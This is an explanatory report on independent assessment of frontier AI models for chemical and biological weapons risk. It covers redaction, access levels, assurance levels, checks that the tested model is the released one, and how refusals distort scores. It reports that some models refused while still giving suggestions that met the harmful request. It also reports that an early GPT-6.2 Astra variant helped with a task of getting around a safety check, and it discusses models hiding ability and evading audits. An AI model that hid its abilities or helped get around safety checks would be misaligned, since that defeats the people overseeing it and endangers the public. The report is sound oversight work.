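The comparison can miss a small leak, because scores also vary by chance. Suppose the two sets have 100 equally difficult questions each, and a model that has seen none of them would get about 60% right on either. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 7 percentage points. Chance alone would produce gaps of up to about 14 points in 19 out of 20 comparisons. With 400 questions in each set, that range shrinks to about 7 points.

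Questions are hard to keep private when the developer hosts the model, because every question, including those in the holdout set, passes through the developer's servers. The agreement should therefore state who may read the logs and when the developer must delete them.

### What the developer may redact

SecureBio sends its report to the developer before publication so that the developer can identify confidential business information for removal. The developer may not use this right to hide the model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

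Broader redaction rights can leave readers with little evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. As Boero (2026) had reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, and METR freely published its main ones about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

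An assessor who has seen the full text can check the reasons for each redaction. METR (2026) did this in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made four redactions to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction also protected operational security. It judged that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

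### Evidence too dangerous to publish

In chemistry and biology, the assessor also has reason to withhold evidence, because a transcript that proves a model can help with a weapon may itself help someone make one. SecureBio withholds anything in the refusal set of BioTIER, its guide to which biological requests a model should refuse. It also withholds anything it judges hazardous after consulting academics, civil society and governments.

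Secrecy about weapons information lasts longer than commercial secrecy. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for redactions with a time limit, which suits training methods that competitors will eventually discover for themselves. Instructions for a weapon may be as dangerous in ten years as they are now, so no one can promise that readers will eventually see the evidence. Even a summary can be dangerous if it shows an attacker which parts of a plan the model handles best.

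Some findings can be summarized with little loss. Readers could understand the gap that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, and OpenAI's correction, without seeing the requests. A judgment that a model falls short of CB-2 loses more in summary, because readers who can't see the plans that specialists rated have to take both the specialists' expertise and their reasoning on trust.

AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices protect an assessment from pressure and concealment, but they can't replace scrutiny by other researchers. An assessor could take no money from the developer, control its own methods, publish every unfavourable finding and follow all of SecureBio's rules, yet still publish its experts' mistaken conclusion that a dangerous plan would fail. In most sciences, other researchers could find that mistake in the published evidence. Here, some of the evidence would be redacted, and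 the assessor's statement that the redactions don't affect the conclusion would come from the same experts who made the mistake.

A second assessor could review the full evidence. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to use several evaluators and let them report where their conclusions differ. When the verdict is close, two teams could write their conclusions separately before comparing them, then publish how far they agreed. A government body would be a good second assessor because it can hold hazardous and classified material. A second assessment would give more people access to dangerous information and take up more of the few available specialists, so it makes most sense for models near a threshold.

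The agreement can also preserve evidence for later checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions escrow, in which a third party holds an assessor's notes. It also warns that too much developer control over notes and records could undermine an assessment's independence or credibility. If a model later proved more dangerous than the assessor had thought, an authorised reviewer could find out whether the experts had lacked evidence or misread what they had.

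### When the assessor wrote the tests

SecureBio sometimes builds the tests that developers use. *SecureBio*, an online profile of its part in the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, lists three that it co-developed: the Virology Capabilities Test, the test on screening DNA orders, and a set of long virology tasks made with Deloitte and Signature Science. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio among the evaluators the company was working with.

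Whether this is a conflict depends on what Anthropic asks SecureBio to do. Someone who wrote a test is well placed to run it and to notice when a developer has used it badly, as happened with the easier format in OpenAI's o3 report. But if Anthropic asks whether the test measures the right skill, SecureBio would be judging its own work. It might again miss a gap it overlooked when writing the questions, and it has a professional interest in the test's reputation.

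SecureBio could have reviewed the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 with little conflict of interest, since the verdict depended mostly on red-teaming and the automated tests came from Dyno. Future verdicts may involve more conflict. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, recommends that Anthropic work with outsiders on new CB-2 tests and commission independent risk assessments. Because there are so few specialists, the same organisation could easily do both. Anthropic could then ask SecureBio to run the tests and someone else to review their design, and readers should know who wrote each test.

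The same few organisations have also shaped the reporting standards. Staff from SecureBio and METR helped write STREAM, and both organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum and helped develop its AEF-1 standard. That makes the standards more practical, but someone with no stake in the tests or the standards should sometimes review them.

### Depending on the next invitation

Even an unpaid assessor needs the developer's cooperation to test the next unreleased model. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly for fear of never being invited back. None of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would reveal that motive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes more generally that researchers who probe a company's models may lose access or face legal threats.

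An assessor that accepts only unpaid work still faces this pressure. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an assessor or pays one. A specialist nonprofit may be especially exposed, because its reputation, hiring and fundraising can depend on seeing new models early. A government body has other work and other sources of information, but the UK institute's apparent exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 suggests that its access isn't secure either.

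In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and calls for funding that would continue even after such conclusions. Retaliation is hard to prove when a developer can choose another evaluator. An agreement that covers several releases would help more, particularly if the developer had to publish its reasons for ending it early.

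Assessors who work with a developer for a long time may come to share its assumptions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators to reduce this risk. In biology there may be too few qualified organisations for developers to switch often, but an assessor could change the people who write the verdict while the agreement continues.

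## Levels of access and what each allows an assessor to conclude

Before testing starts, the developer and the assessor have to agree on how much access the assessor will have. A team that has used only the public product can't determine how capable the model is without its safeguards, however expert and independent the team is. The phrase "pre-release access" is vague because it could describe six days with a filtered product or two months with access to the model's internal workings.

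### Model, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three quantities: access to the model, access to non-public information about it, and time. A developer can be generous with one and sparing with the others. They divide model access into four depths:

- With no access before release, the assessor has only the commercial product. Its safeguards hide what the model could otherwise do, and usage limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics.
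- Black-box access allows the assessor to send prompts and read answers before release. It can include several checkpoints, reduced-safeguard variants, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and a switch that turns the classifiers off.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. The assessor may see the probability of each possible next token, read the classifiers' responses, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the assessor's own data.
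- White-box access adds the model's full internal states, training signals and classifiers. The assessor can alter the internal states and choose what the model learns to optimise in fine-tuning.

Black-box access gives a biosecurity assessor much of what they need, since it includes both the option to switch off the classifiers and the variant with reduced safeguards. Grey-box access makes the results more precise. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question. An assessor who can only count right answers needs about 320 attempts to estimate that chance to within 5 percentage points, while one who sees the token probabilities can read it directly. Token probabilities are of little use for a long task such as planning an experiment, which has no single right answer. Fine-tuning helps with such tasks because further training can remove refusals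 or bring out abilities that prompting missed, which gives a better idea of the most the model can do.

Charnock and colleagues sort non-public information into four types and grade how much of each the developer discloses. "Dual-use" material has both peaceful and harmful applications.

| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out, dual-use topics left in | Proportion of dual-use data, and an estimate of how much got past the filters | Full composition, curation methods and controlled searches of the data |
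| Deployment | The standing instructions, tools and permissions the model has | Non-public settings for tools, data access and sampling | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| The developer's own tests | Short statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports, red-teaming transcripts and analyses of the safeguards |
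| Safeguards | A list of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident | Error rates, thresholds and design of the filters | Direct access to the classifiers, the data used to train refusals, and rules for staff access |

In one case of minimal access, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. If OpenAI answered truthfully, METR would have learned of any direct contradiction, but it could not judge whether the internal tests were any good. An assessor could judge that from red-teaming transcripts, but in biology these may also contain hazardous information, so Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting such material to assessors with strong security.

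Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly had only one week. In three weeks or less, an assessor can usually run existing tests and basic red-teaming, but is unlikely to have time to design new tests, build supporting software or repeat a failed run. SecureBio's recent work fell within those three weeks. It had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, and it delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on the fifteenth weekday, counting from the first day of access.

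More of one resource, such as model access, time or documentation, can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, access to token probabilities saves time because the assessor needs fewer attempts. But an assessor with only a week can't make use of a thousand pages of internal reports, and no amount of documentation will reliably reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

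### What counts as "appropriate" access

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code links "appropriate" to three standards. "Best practice" means what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks, "the state of the art" means the forefront of research and practice, and "more innovative" processes go beyond the state of the art. The Code doesn't specify which kinds of access meet each standard, but it does state that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

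Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to fill the gap. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: checkpoints, reduced-safeguard variants, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, classifier responses | White-box: internal states, training signals, custom training objectives, full access to classifiers |
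| Information | Minimal on training data, deployment and internal tests, but substantial on safeguards | Adds tool and sampling settings, and detailed test methods | Adds a breakdown of training data, design of agent software, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, safety datasets and staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
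| When it might suit | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The last row is the researchers' reading of the Code, and they accept that others may read it differently. They also warn that best practice or state-of-the-art methods may not be enough to comply.

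The researchers based the levels partly on the Code's requirements and partly on what developers had already done. For example, the Code asks evaluators to assess how well safeguards work, so even AL1 includes a lot of information about them. Precedents for AL2 include OpenAI and Anthropic giving the UK and US institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with design details and known weaknesses. In January 2026 the researchers knew of no developer that had given an outsider more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The state of the art will change as developers offer more, so a bundle that counts as innovative now may later become ordinary.

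Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones, yet they give it the same 20-day minimum as AL2. A developer could therefore give assessors only the minimum time for AL1 and still allow serious new work. SecureBio had six days with GPT-5.5, well short of that minimum, even though it had access to two checkpoints and the biological filter was off.

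The bundled access levels also fit chemical and biological verdicts imperfectly. Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depended mainly on expert red-teaming, so an assessor would learn more from the full transcripts and ratings than from the model's internal states. Charnock and colleagues place both at AL3, but allow a developer to offer different levels for different aspects of access. For such a verdict, an assessor could sensibly request AL1 access to the model, AL3 information about the developer's tests, and enough weeks to read it.

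### How much confidence an audit gives

Access Levels describe what an assessor receives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far a reader can rely on the assessor's conclusion. Confidence in that conclusion depends on access, but also on how much the assessor checked for itself and whether it could have detected deliberate deception. An assessor with two weeks of white-box access could still offer only limited assurance if it accepted the company's explanations at face value.

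| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system through several versions | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box testing, internal documents and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples examined, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
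| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring with white-box access | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by several teams, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

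Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

The level numbers in the two schemes don't correspond. For example, Brundage and colleagues include the model's raw scores for each possible token in AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. The AALs also concern the company as a whole, so at AAL-1 an auditor can say little about systems it did not examine. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra resembles an AAL-1 audit in length and methods. It is good evidence about the variants SecureBio tested, but not about every way OpenAI uses the model.

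### What each kind of access adds

The next table applies these distinctions to chemical and biological claims. It lists arrangements roughly from least to most demanding for the developer, but an assessor need not follow them in order. For example, METR has reviewed unredacted evidence without running new tests for the review.

| Access | Claims the assessor can now check | What remains open | Cost in security and staff time |
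|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the published evidence supports the verdict, and what changed since earlier models | Whether the evidence is complete and accurate | No new exposure, and no staff time beyond writing the documents |
| Production model | Whether the product blocks the assessor's hazardous requests, and how often it blocks harmless biology or chemistry | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Little exposure, and a few hours to set up accounts and raise usage limits |
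| System-level safeguards off | How often the model itself refuses hazardous requests | Abilities that those refusals hide | Possible leaks of hazardous answers, and staff to control the accounts |
| Reduced-safeguard variant | How well the model performs on weapons-related tasks when it doesn't refuse | Whether better elicitation would bring out more, and whether the variant matches the release | Serious misuse if someone steals or abuses the account, and staff to prepare the variant and vet its users |
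| Fine-tuning or internals | Whether further training restores knowledge the developer tried to remove, and whether the model is hiding ability | How the developer reached its verdict, and whether an attacker could turn the ability into a weapon | Exposure of trade secrets and, at worst, model weights, with engineers to build and supervise secure access |
| Unredacted evidence with questions | Whether experts' ratings and transcripts support the verdict, and whether staff disagreed | Whatever the developer leaves out, and the accuracy of its answers | Exposure of hazardous transcripts and unpublished weaknesses, with senior staff needed to answer questions |
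| Employee-like access | Whether practice matches the documents, and whether safeguards cover internal and special deployments | Whether the model's designs would work in a laboratory, and well-hidden deception | The broadest exposure, plus equipment, workspace, vetting and staff time for as long as the access lasts |

Turning the classifiers off takes little effort compared with what it can reveal. SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals by testing with the classifiers off. An assessor limited to the product, with its classifiers on, would have missed it.

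Assessors need to test refusals and ability separately. If a model refuses 90 of 100 hazardous questions and answers the other ten correctly, its raw score is 10%, but nobody knows how it would have done on the 90. An assessor can conclude from this result that the model usually refuses, but needs a variant with reduced safeguards to conclude that it lacks the knowledge.

The value of fine-tuning to an assessor depends on how an attacker could get the model. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially useful when users can fine-tune the model or download its weights. For a closed model that outsiders can't fine-tune, it mostly shows what would happen if someone stole the weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can protect its stored weights badly even if its public product is well protected, and a thief could run them without any of the product's safeguards.

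An assessor with unredacted evidence can examine the developer's reasoning rather than the model itself. The non-public material for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* consisted of five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its earlier review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR also interviewed key employees. Neither review concerned weapons, but a biosecurity assessor reviewing a CB-2 verdict could use the same kind of access to request every expert's rating, the transcripts behind the lowest and highest ratings, and an explanation of how Anthropic weighed them.

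An assessor who tests only the model can miss some failures. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors' conversations for months, during which an assessor testing the public product could have found every classifier working. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the most visible system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. Employee-like access would have given an assessor a chance to notice the gap, but no guarantee, since the gap lasted eleven months even though Anthropic's own employees had such access.

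Wider access also makes the assessor a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A similar theft from a biosecurity assessor could expose hazardous transcripts or give the thief access to a model without refusals.

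Developers can reduce the risk without refusing access. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of every file an assessor opens, and supervised rooms for reading documents on site. An assessor can also do some grey-box and white-box work through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Standard contract terms and a staff member who coordinates the assessment would save both sides time.

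To keep the assessor's questions private, Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments where the developer can't observe or influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from the nonprofit OpenMined that uses isolated areas of advanced AI chips to protect both parties, but only on small systems not in production. For now, an assessor of a full frontier model will probably have to rely partly on a contract.

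### Whether the tested model is the released one

The longer an assessment lasts, the more time the developer has to change the model. Charnock and colleagues note that over 20 business days the model can drift too far from the version the assessor received. Even if the weights stay the same, the developer can add a tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call such changes configuration drift.

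GPT-6.2 Astra's variants refused at such different rates that a report naming only the model, not the variant, could have supported opposite conclusions about its refusals.

An assessor needs to establish that the release candidate it tested has the same weights and settings as the released product. A reduced-safeguard variant differs from the product on purpose, so for that variant the assessor needs to establish that removing the refusals did not also make it noticeably better or worse at biology or chemistry.

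The simplest evidence of which model is being tested is a signed statement from the developer that names the version. The developer can strengthen it with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of weights that changes if the file is altered. Matching codes show that two files are the same. The assessor still has to trust that the model answering its questions is running from the file with that code.

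Comparing answers requires less trust. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at AAL-2 to develop statistical signatures, patterns in a model's behaviour that help confirm whether the audited and deployed models match. For example, the assessor could send the same 300 randomly chosen prompts to both versions, using settings under which a model almost always repeats its answer. If the versions agree on all 300, the assessor can be 95% confident that they would disagree on less than about 1% of similar prompts. General questions could miss a change that affects only virology, so the prompts should include harmless biology and chemistry close to the subjects of the real test.

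Cryptography may eventually make it possible to prove that a released model is the one that was tested. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. According to the paper, a model's output alone is an unreliable guide to its identity. If the developer used the same commitment for the tested and released models, an assessor could confirm that they match without seeing the weights.

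Proving an answer still takes far more computation than generating it, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). An assessor could save money by demanding proof for only a random sample of answers, chosen after the model had responded. If the developer had substituted another model for 5% of the answers, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. In a test with 10,000 answers of equal length, proving 59 of them at 95 times the normal computation would increase the computing bill by a little over half, whereas proving all of them would multiply it by about 95.

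Even a perfect proof of a model's identity would not show which classifiers and other settings surrounded it, so the assessor would have to check those separately. It also would not show that the reduced-safeguard variant performs similarly to the release candidate, since the two have different weights by design. The assessor can test this by comparing them on harmless tasks that both will answer. If they perform equally well on ordinary molecular biology, for example, the variant's results on hazardous tasks probably apply to the release candidate too. If the variant does worse, its scores on hazardous tasks may understate what the released model could do for an attacker who got past its refusals.

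A practical arrangement would give the assessor an early checkpoint for developing its tests, then a few days with the release candidate to repeat a short selection of them. After launch, the assessor could rerun the harmless tests from that selection on the public product and withdraw or qualify its findings if the results had changed. This takes less time than repeating the whole assessment, and it suits a developer that makes its last changes just before release.

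### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It had committed to stronger outside assessment in September, and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. It wanted evaluators to see the private material, understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and report their conclusions.

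METR's six-person team has company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September, it said that evaluators embedded in the company could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. In a weapons assessment, this access could also settle much of the uncertainty about checkpoints, because the assessor could trace how the version that experts tested became the one that customers received. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see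 or how they should report it, so two companies could use "employee-like" to describe quite different arrangements.

An assessor with the same access as an employee can learn what the company knows, but more access won't help if the company doesn't know the answer. In its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, the first under the new approach, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. The same limit would apply to CB-2, where Anthropic has had to judge biological designs that it could not test in practice.

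Employee-like access also doesn't give an AI evaluator expertise in biology. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The team with the deepest announced access to Anthropic comes from METR, not from a biosecurity organisation such as SecureBio.

In October, Anthropic announced new employee-like access for METR. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators it was working with, but did not announce the same access for them. Accenture's remit is broad and could include chemical and biological misuse, but Anthropic's description is too general to confirm that.

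It is unclear how much access SecureBio has to Anthropic's models and evidence, or whether any of that access concerns chemical weapons. Its known tests for Anthropic and OpenAI are all biological. SecureBio has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and that review may have touched on chemistry because Anthropic uses the same thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Even if it did, this would not show that SecureBio had tested a model's chemical abilities.

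Until Anthropic or SecureBio states the scope, readers should not assume that SecureBio has checked the chemical weapons part of any verdict. Chemistry may need a second opinion more than biology, since the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed widely. SecureBio could bring in chemists, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire subcontractors for specialised fields. Its report could then give separate conclusions for chemical and biological weapons and state the access and expertise behind each.

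## Testing a model before release

A third-party assessment depends heavily on which versions of the model the developer supplies. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had only checkpoints that could still refuse requests. When it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November, it also had a version without refusals, so it could distinguish refusal from a lack of ability.

### GPT-5.5

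SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI's biological filter was off during this period, but the model kept its trained refusals. SecureBio ran four question benchmarks on the newer checkpoint, with the model set to reason at length.

| Benchmark | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, with images (322 questions) | 52.0% | None |
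| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World-Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have (96 questions) | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The model outscored every human expert on all four tests, except for one person who answered only two questions on World-Class Biology. On the virology test, the expert baseline was about 22%, less than half the model's score. Experts often answered only some of the questions, so individual scores may be based on only a few answers.

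Results on the agent tasks were less clear. One set, ABC-Bench, has three tasks that combine biology with programming, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on each and beat the median expert, but set no records. The other set, ABLE, covers nine steps of a protein design project that uses specialised AI tools. GPT-5.5 refused so often on most of these steps that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

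Some refusals were also incomplete. The model would say it could not help, offer a safer alternative, and then give suggestions that met the original request. On one ABLE task, the model earned points even though every attempt contained a refusal statement.

Three SecureBio scientists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the two checkpoints to assess how much the models knew and how willing they were to answer high-risk questions. The models usually discussed dangerous topics conceptually and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought that withholding this detail probably limits uplift for novices, but that the conceptual answers might still help experienced people plan.

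The experts' conversations with the model provided evidence that a fixed set of questions could not have provided. When an expert described some samples and a research aim, the newer checkpoint proposed experiments that largely matched those in a study that had not yet been published. It also misread a paper and defended its false conclusion until the expert pointed out the error. In two of the experts' fields, refusals made it hard to find the limits of the model's knowledge.

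SecureBio did not systematically test the checkpoints against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It was therefore unsure whether the refusals would stop a highly motivated user, and some had already weakened when the experts changed how they asked. It also found direct comparison with GPT-5.4 difficult because the two models had different safeguards. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

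A pre-release checkpoint's scores may not match those of the released model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, compared with 53.2% for its April checkpoint. Further training could explain the difference, but so could different settings or supporting software.

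### GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October to 13 November and received updated variants from OpenAI on 6 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio published its own summary of the tests on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

All the variants used the same underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. The "railfree" variant, which OpenAI also calls "helpful-only", had neither biological classifiers nor trained refusals. SecureBio gave each variant the same kind of harmful task, in which an agent has to get around a safety check outside the model.

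| Variant | Biological classifiers | Trained refusals | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early variant | Off | In place | 2.1% |
| Updated variant | Off | In place | 100% |
| Railfree variant | Off | Removed | 0% |
| Three production configurations | On | In place | 100% |

The early variant's trained refusals had almost no effect on these requests. The model sometimes replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and helped with the rest. SecureBio noted that this can reduce the direct risk, but that the user could still apply the advice to the dangerous material.

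As an invented example, suppose the classifiers miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If the model itself refuses 98% of those, only 1 dangerous request in 5,000 succeeds. If it refuses 2.1%, about 1 in 100 succeeds. The real benefit of the model's refusals is probably smaller than this, because a request that gets past the classifiers may get past the model too.

The capability results were mixed. The early variant scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on a revised version that makes shortcuts harder, which suggests that shortcuts do not explain the high score. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology.

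To measure what the model could do when it did not refuse, SecureBio tested the railfree variant. It scored 69.8% on the harmful task, slightly below the 72.8% that GPT-6 Astra had scored without safeguards.

### Whether OpenAI made a general repair

The updated variant passed the test that had exposed the fault, which shows that OpenAI fixed the model's behaviour on those requests. It does not show how the model would respond to a different harmful task, or to the same task worded differently. SecureBio bars developers from training on its tests, but OpenAI knew which kind of task the model had failed and could write similar examples of its own. Training on them might improve the model's behaviour on harmful requests generally, or only on requests of that kind.

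The repair may have been broader. Earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of these requests, so OpenAI may only have had to restore a behaviour that later training had weakened. Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI had adjusted how both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. That adjustment may or may not be the change that fixed the behaviour seen in SecureBio's test.

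A better check would use new requests written by people who had not seen the first set. It would include other kinds of harmful task, to test how far the repair extends, and harmless requests on similar subjects, to test whether the model now refuses too much. OpenAI does something similar in its own jailbreak tests. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in one set came from an attacking AI system whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. Results on those prompts can show whether the model resists only the attacks it was trained on.

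If a model refuses all of 100 randomly chosen new requests, an assessor can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 3% of similar ones. Even a low rate leaves some risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. OpenAI's tests with multi-turn attackers account for this by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

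### How refusals hide ability

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 35, answers 45 correctly and gets 20 wrong. An assessor can score this in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 45 correct out of 100 | 45% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 45 correct out of the 65 answered | 69% |
| Lowest possible score without refusals | 45 correct, plus none of the 35 | 45% |
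| Highest possible score without refusals | 45 correct, plus all of the 35 | 80% |

The raw score counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The refusal-corrected score leaves refusals out, so it matches the model's true ability only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

The 69% figure may be inaccurate because models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous. It is too high if those questions are harder than the rest, either because they call for specialised knowledge or because the developer removed relevant material from the training data. But the refused questions could also be easier, since a model may recognise a famous hazard that it knows a lot about and answer an obscure question whose danger it misses. In that case, 69% is too low.

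Refusals affected the comparisons in the GPT-5.5 assessment. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 had a refusal-corrected score of 57.2%, four points above GPT-5.5, but it refused about 16% of the questions. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere from about 48% to 64%, so the result does not show which model knows more. On the human pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 also had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, so its corrected score is very weak evidence of how it would have done on the whole test.

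A reduced-safeguard variant can remove most of this uncertainty. Suppose the variant answers all 100 questions in the example, getting 45 right of the 65 that the original model answered and 13 right of the 35 that it refused. The variant scores 58%, so the refusal-corrected score of 69% overstated the model's ability by 11 points. Without such a variant, an assessor should publish the share of refusals and the full range of possible scores alongside the corrected score.

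Removing refusals can also change a model's performance a little. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and a new helpful-only version on several biological prediction tasks. On a task involving changes to a well-studied protein, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On another, which used unpublished laboratory results, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. Because either version can score higher, it makes sense to test both and use the higher score to estimate the most a model can do.

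Assessors also need to measure how much help a model gives after it says it is refusing. SecureBio's corrected ABLE score for GPT-5.5 left out every attempt with a refusal statement, even if the model went on to give a useful answer. That is reasonable for comparing ability on attempts without refusals, but to someone trying to cause harm, the useful answer matters more than the statement.

### Getting the best performance in a short time

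Assessors have to balance comparing models fairly against drawing out each model's full capabilities. SecureBio tests all the models on its public dashboard with the same process and configurations, so a difference in scores is less likely to come from the set-up. But the best set-up for one model may not suit another, and an attacker would use whichever set-up worked. For its pre-release assessments, SecureBio also takes OpenAI's suggestions for getting the most from a model. OpenAI knows its models best, although a developer hoping for a low score would have little reason to offer its best ideas.

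Some low scores have causes that an attacker could easily fix. In the ABC-Bench tasks, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes submitted code with simple errors, such as wrong indentation. Software that checked the code and prompted the model to retry might have raised its score. The budget for each attempt also affects scores, as the RNA test showed. Assessors can read the transcripts to tell whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge, made a small mistake or ran out of time.

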